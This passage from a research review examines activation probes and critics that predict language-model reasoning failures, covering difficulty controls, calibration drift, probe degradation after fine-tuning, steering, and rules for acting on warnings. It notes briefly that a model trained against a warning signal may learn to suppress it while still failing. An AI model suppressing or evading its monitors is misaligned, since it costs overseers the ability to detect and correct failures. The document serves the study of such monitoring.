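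Bulut then rebuilt an experiment in which a probe had predicted correctness from the first four tokens of a response. This time, a 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. Across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849, close to the original 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, it was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The within-problem comparison used the 22 problems with enough failures, which contain 94% of all failures.

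A probe trained across problems might miss a signal that exists only within individual problems. Bulut checked for this by subtracting each problem's average activations before training. The new probe performed at chance at token 4 and reached 0.556 at token 32. Most of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the failing responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first.

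Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed in advance, on problems kept out of training. A baseline using question features, including a human difficulty rating, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The interval for the gain, −0.054 to +0.167, is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. The same-question result is much stronger evidence, though it comes from one small model and covers only mathematics.

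### A signal that survives the same-question test

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found a difference between attempts at the same question. The 2.6-billion-parameter model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token, answered synthetic logic questions. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of responses that hadn't stated an answer by then.

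On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Kirin then added measures of difficulty, such as the length of the required proof, to the token-confidence baseline and tested it on 1,164 new questions. This baseline scored 0.681, and the activations alone scored 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline, with an interval that just includes zero. Much of the probe's original advantage came from comparing it with a baseline that left out difficulty.

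Kirin next paired a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). The question's difficulty can't explain this result, since it was the same for both answers. But a word-frequency classifier that used the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%, and a fine-tuned language model did about as well. The probe had detected something about the attempt, but the text contained that information too.

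In 78% of the 237 such pairs, the wrong response reached its answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. This resembles the short failures in Bulut's data, and in both cases the same-question signal may mostly identify attempts where the model is about to answer too soon. The signal may also be specific to this task and model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics and 57% on a sibling model, and neither result differs reliably from chance.

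### Would a fresh start at equal cost do better?

A model can fail after a warning state because this attempt has gone wrong or because it can't solve the problem within its budget. Resampling from the partial text doesn't distinguish between these causes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on wrong commitments, continuations that started before the commitment still failed more than 80% of the time.

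Bulut compared continuing an attempt with starting again, mainly to test the opposite claim, that a response contains a breakthrough after which success becomes likely. Two small models each attempted 89 mathematics problems, giving 178 model-problem pairs. Bulut cut each response at various points and sampled four continuations from each point, each up to 1,024 reasoning tokens long. Bulut defined a breakthrough as the first point where at least three of the four continuations succeeded, provided that at least three also succeeded at the next point.

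Such a jump may only mean that the remaining work now fits into 1,024 tokens. Bulut therefore estimated the success rate of fresh attempts with the same total budget, which is 4,096 tokens if the cut came after 3,072. Continuing beat a fresh start by at least 50 percentage points in three of the 178 pairs, but in two of those three, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens usually solved the problem. The partial response seemed to make the difference in only the remaining pair.

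Continuing from the partial response succeeded more often than restarting in all nine cases with exactly matched budgets, by a median of 31 percentage points. However, Bulut had selected these cases because continuations from the last cut usually succeeded, which favours continuing. When given up to 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts reached the 75% success threshold in 11 of 13 cases selected this way. The earlier reasoning therefore mostly saved tokens rather than making an otherwise impossible answer possible.

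Many of Ministral-3's failures came from running out of tokens. On the 49 problems added last, leaving out those it solved almost immediately, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. For Gemma-4, the share stayed between 10% and 12%. A warning state that predicts failure under a tight limit may therefore show only that the model needs more tokens. Kirin found a similar problem in school mathematics, where 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of readable answers were correct with a limit of 448.

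One could run the same comparison after an alarm. If fresh attempts fail as often as continuations given equal computation, the alarm reflects a hard problem, and restarting won't help. If fresh attempts succeed much more often, this attempt has probably gone wrong. Bulut measures computation in generated tokens, which usually understates what a restart needs relative to a continuation, because a continuation can reuse stored results.

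### Controls that separate the explanations

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train on shuffled labels | The procedure finds patterns in noise | Difficulty, length and persistence |
| Split the data by task | The probe has memorised particular tasks | The probe recognises hard tasks in general |
| Compare texts of equal length | The probe only measures length | Difficulty |
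| Add a baseline of question features | Those features explain the prediction | Aspects of difficulty that the baseline misses |
| Compare attempts at the same question | Difficulty explains the prediction | The signal is also visible in the text |
| Train a strong classifier on the question and the text so far | A text classifier of that kind does as well | A better text classifier could catch up |
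| Forecast "no change" | The probe only detects the current state | Difficulty |
| Restart at equal cost | The problem alone explains the failures | Whether a text monitor would notice the same attempts |

Some recent studies build these controls into their main comparisons. *Settle* (2026) trains models to decide when to stop reasoning. It also calculates an AUROC that compares partial responses only with others that have the same number of tokens, so a score based on length gets exactly 0.5. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares its classifier with the strongest baseline that uses no activations, and calculates intervals by resampling whole problems.

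Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty most completely, but it requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If the model fails 5% of the time on every question, two attempts per question produce both a success and a failure on only 9.5% of questions, and ten attempts do on 40%. In practice, failures cluster on a few hard questions, so mixed results are even rarer. Kirin sampled four answers to each of 1,164 questions from the sibling model, and only 74 had both a correct and a wrong answer.

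## Does the warning still work on new tasks, and when people act on it?

Even a signal that passes all of these controls has passed them for one model, one mix of tasks and one way of sampling. Its conditional failure probability belongs to that combination. If the tasks fall into several kinds *k*, then

P(F | W) = Σ P(F | W, *k*) × P(*k* | W),

where P(*k* | W) is the share of warned runs that come from tasks of kind *k*. Suppose 80% of warned runs fail on hard tasks and 20% on easy ones. If hard tasks supply three quarters of the warned runs, P(F | W) is 0.65. If they supply one quarter, it is 0.35, although the model and the warning state are the same. Sampling settings can matter just as much, as with the repetition loops that only a top-p cut-off makes inescapable.

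### Ranking and calibration on new tasks

On new tasks, a monitor may stop giving failing runs higher scores than sound ones. It may also rank them as well as before but state the wrong probabilities. Suppose an operator calibrates a monitor on tasks where 30% of runs fail, then moves it to tasks where 5% do. If failing runs still get the same spread of scores as before, and so do sound runs, the AUROC doesn't change. But a score of 0.5, which used to mean even odds, now means odds of

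1 × (0.05/0.95)/(0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.12,

or a probability of 0.11.

Something similar happens when the language changes. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model will succeed before it answers. Probes trained in English could still rank many problems in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines language models that grade answers, also reports that calibration drifted across subject areas independently of ranking.

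An operator can repair calibration by collecting labelled cases from the new tasks and mapping each score to the failure rate observed there. In the study of graders, recalibrating directly on the new area worked best, while a method that corrects only for a changed base rate did not reliably improve the Brier score.

Recalibration can't restore a lost ranking. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes predicting whether answers to medical questions are correct lost an average of 0.095 in AUROC when the questions were no longer written in textbook style. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the separation between correct and incorrect long answers weakened on datasets left out of training and largely collapsed on different kinds of task. Probes trained on each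 new task still worked, so the activations still contained the information, but in a form that the old probe could not detect. How badly a probe transferred also depended on how the researchers graded the answers.

*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes on activations do well on familiar tasks but lose much of their advantage on new ones, while several measures computed from the model's output probabilities perform more consistently. A signal that is weaker on familiar tasks may therefore be the better choice for new ones.

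Thresholds have the same problem, as happened with the repetition-loop probes on new kinds of prompts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests failure probes for robots with a method that sets a threshold only when the data can support the required limits. On familiar tasks, false alarms stayed within the limit in every run where the method set a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, they stayed within it in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on the limit. With a simpler method that always set a threshold, they did so in at most 21% of runs.

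### What a model update does to a probe

Developers often change a model after someone has trained a probe on it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the updated models. The probes covered four targets at six layers, which gave 2,520 comparisons.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, caused a drop that large in 43% of comparisons, and in 54% when Duan fine-tuned a quantized model. After either kind of fine-tuning, about one probe in seven fell below an AUROC of 0.70. Across all comparisons, drops of this size were most common for probes that detect personal data, at 57%, compared with 8%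 for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

AUROC can understate how much detection has worsened. For the probes that flag high-stakes messages, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 11.7 percentage points.

In most cases the fine-tuned model still represented the property, but along a different direction. Duan could therefore repair probes without labels by running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. The probes for personal data recovered nearly all of it.

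These probes classify prompts, though, and an update doesn't change whether a prompt contains a phone number. An update may change how often the model fails. Realigning the activations can make the old warning state readable again, but the operator still has to measure P(F | W) on the new model. Training a model against a warning signal can also break the signal's link with failure, because the model may learn to suppress the signal and still fail.

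### Indicator and cause

A falling barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle doesn't prevent them. Similarly, changing a probe's score may do nothing to prevent the failure it predicts. It is less clear whether changing the activations would help, because the model uses them to compute everything that follows. Researchers test whether an internal state contributes to failures by changing it and checking how that affects them.

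Steering adds a direction *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of *h* along *v*, giving *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v* if *v* has length 1. For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), steering with *α* = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4).

Steering may change a model's behaviour only by pushing its activations further than they would go on their own. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) studied a feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that tends to be active when a question names something the model knows little about. Strong steering along this feature raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high value from its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero.

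If ablating a direction changes the behaviour, the model was relying on that direction. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still use the direction, since other components can carry the same information or make up for the loss. Che and Li used a milder edit, swapping values between questions about known and unknown things, to test both whether the state can produce the behaviour and whether the behaviour depends on it. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting the value from an unknown question into a known one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined, while the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the figures for a similar direction were 27% and 61%. So adding a state can produce most of a change in behaviour even when removing the state has little effect, and the opposite can also happen.

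Like a barometer, a model's internal state can predict a failure without giving a way to prevent it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe distinguished these from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model made up an answer only about 70% of the time, so the state the probe read was only a leading indicator of fabrication. Adding the difference between the average activations for invented and real things should have made the model more cautious, but it made the model fabricate more. Adding a direction built from the words that open cautious answers cut fabrication to about 40%.

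Other signals do seem to be causes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering the internal confidence of Gemma 3 27B changed how often it declined to answer, mainly by moving confidence between the answer options and the option to abstain.

Detection may also transfer between models more easily than control. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a probe for unanswerable questions kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance AUROC after transfer to another model. A transferred steering direction had 30% to 79% of the effect of that model's own direction.

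A non-causal signal can still be useful if the remedy is to restart the run, call a person or switch to a stronger model, because the signal then only has to predict failure. The state it measures has to cause the failure only if the remedy works by changing that state.

### When to act on a warning

Acting on a warning can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the probability of failure after the warning, *r* the share of failing runs that the remedy rescues, *h* the share of sound runs that it spoils, and *c* its cost, measured so that one failure costs 1. (This *h* is a share of runs, not a list of activations.) The expected gain from acting is

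*pr* − (1 − *p*)*h* − *c*,

which is positive when

*p* > (*h* + *c*)/(*r* + *h*).

With *r* = 0.3, *h* = 0.1 and *c* = 0, the threshold is 0.25, so a remedy that rescues only 30% of failing runs can be worth using even if most warned runs would have succeeded. The repetition-loop probe on Apertus, with a conditional failure probability of 28% before the loop begins, is just above this threshold. If *c* were 0.04, the threshold would rise to 0.35 and the same warning would no longer justify the remedy.

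Even a deterministic precursor doesn't justify applying a remedy that never works, because when *p* is 1, the rule reduces to *r* > *c*.

### Trials of acting on a signal

Gao cites a case in which acting on good predictions made agents perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from an agent's steps whether the run will fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the text. The table gives success rates with and without the undo version, using the critic's raw probabilities.

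| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated housework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 53.3% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 13.3% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax lost 26 points on HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues report that the ratio of spoiling to rescuing for this agent was 7.3 to 1. If that is the ratio of *h* to *r* in the rule above, the critic would be worthwhile only if more than 88% of runs failed without it. If it compares numbers of runs instead, the threshold is about 80%. Only 36% of runs failed without the critic, which is well below both thresholds.

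The 0.94 is also less reliable because the 1,372 test samples came from just 21 tasks. But better predictions might not have helped much. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the agent succeeded 49% of the time when it was interrupted at random steps as often as the critic interrupted it, 51% when the critic chose the steps in the same test, and 57% when it was left alone. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already about to give the right answer.

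Vasudev and colleagues recommend testing the critic on about 50 tasks, with and without it, before deploying it. In their trial on ALFWorld, 89% of runs failed without the critic. The critic fixed about 12% of these runs but caused about 56% of the otherwise successful ones to fail. At those rates, it helps only if more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of runs would fail without it, so it should have helped slightly, and it did. In the full test, the largest gain that was clearly more than chance was 2.8 points, from the version that adds a warning.

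Such a trial should also run each task twice with the critic off, because an agent that samples its output can fail a task once and pass it the next time without any critic. On HotPotQA, a perfect choice between two Qwen runs would raise success from 57% to 68%, so about a quarter of failures turn into successes on a second attempt. A simple comparison of runs with and without the critic counts these as rescues, and counts successes that turn into failures by chance as spoiled by the critic. These chance changes cancel in the net effect, but they inflate both *r* and *h*. The repeated runs would show how much of each is due to chance.

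The restart method in the "thinking traps" study acts more selectively. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict where a response made its wrong commitment and how likely it was to escape. If the predicted chance of escape was at least 0.6, the system left the response alone. Otherwise it cut the response before the commitment and restarted. In the worst cases, it also raised the temperature or added an instruction to rethink the problem. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 points for the 8-billion model and 1.5 points for the 20-billion model, but fell by 1.4 points for the largest, a 120-billion model. The mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the smaller differences could be noise.

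Comparing versions of the method on four of the benchmarks is more informative. The table gives average accuracy.

| | 4 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No restart | 54.0% | 71.5% |
| Restart at every detected trap | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Restart according to escape probability | 56.4% | 73.9% |
| The same, after reading only the first 20% of the response | 54.1% | 72.7% |

For the larger model, restarting after every warning was worse than doing nothing, while restarting selectively was better, so the same warning can help or hurt depending on the rule for acting on it. The last row matters most for early warning. With partial responses, the smaller model loses almost all of the gain and the larger one loses about half, although Chen and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable. Most of the benefit came from diagnosing responses that were already complete.

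Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues acted on the activations themselves. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (2025), a probe estimates the model's error as *w* · *h*, with *h* again the activations. If the estimate is above a threshold *α*, the method makes the smallest change that brings it down to *α*, which is to add

((*α* − *w* · *h*)/|*w*|²) *w*.

With *w* = (1, 1), *h* = (0.5, 0.3) and *α* = 0.5, the estimated error is 0.8, and the method subtracts 0.15 from each activation. If the estimate is below *α*, the method changes nothing.

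Steering could lower the probe's estimate without making the model more accurate, so Hedström and colleagues choose the threshold *α* by checking whether steering raises accuracy on labelled examples. They steer only if the gain exceeds a margin that allows for chance. With ten candidate thresholds, 99% confidence and, say, 500 examples, that margin is 8.7 percentage points. If no threshold passes, the method does not steer at all on that task.

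In tests on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, steering removed up to 87% of a model's errors in spam detection and up to 53% in a yes/no task. On two sets of exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, 19 of 24 results showed no change. In a task with two possible answers, steering may simply correct a bias towards one of them, which wouldn't help when a model lacks the knowledge to answer an exam question. Caution was still useful, since steering at a fixed strength along a simple classifier's weights reduced accuracy to zero in several cases.

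A probe can also decide when to apply a separate steering direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested this by steering three models towards answering "unknown". Steering only on questions that a probe had flagged made the models decline 29, 25 and 17 percentage points more of the questions they would have got wrong with low confidence. The increases were 25, 12 and 15 points with steering on every question, at a strength that did equal damage on a reference group.

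### When acting hides the failure

When people act on a correct warning and prevent the failure, the warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose 70% of warned runs would fail without intervention, and the remedy rescues 60% of those without causing any others to fail. Only 28% of warned runs now fail. Someone reading the logs might conclude that 72% of the alarms were false and switch the monitor off, and the failures would return. Retraining the monitor on these logs could have the same effect, because it would train the monitor to treat the warning state as fairly safe. A monitor that stops a run at its first alarm leaves even less evidence in the logs, because it also prevents any later attempts. Gao says such a system needs its own evaluation for this reason.

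Operators can keep measuring P(F | W) by withholding the remedy from a random share of alarms. If they withhold it from 100 of 1,000 alarms and 70 of those runs fail, the estimate is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.79. If 28% of the other 900 runs fail, the remedy prevents an estimated 42 failures per 100 alarms. This difference of 0.42 estimates *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*, so the remedy is worth continuing if the difference exceeds *c*, and operators don't need to measure *r* and *h* separately.

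The choice has to be random, because operators left to choose would probably withhold the remedy from the mildest alarms.

Withholding the remedy after 100 alarms also leads to about 42 extra failures in this example. That may be acceptable when the failure is a repetition loop, but not when an agent could delete a customer's data. With such an agent, operators could copy the run at a randomly chosen alarm, apply the remedy to the real run, and let the copy continue untreated in a simulated environment. The copy's failures harm nobody, but they give a good estimate of P(F | W) only if the simulated tools and users respond much as the real ones would.
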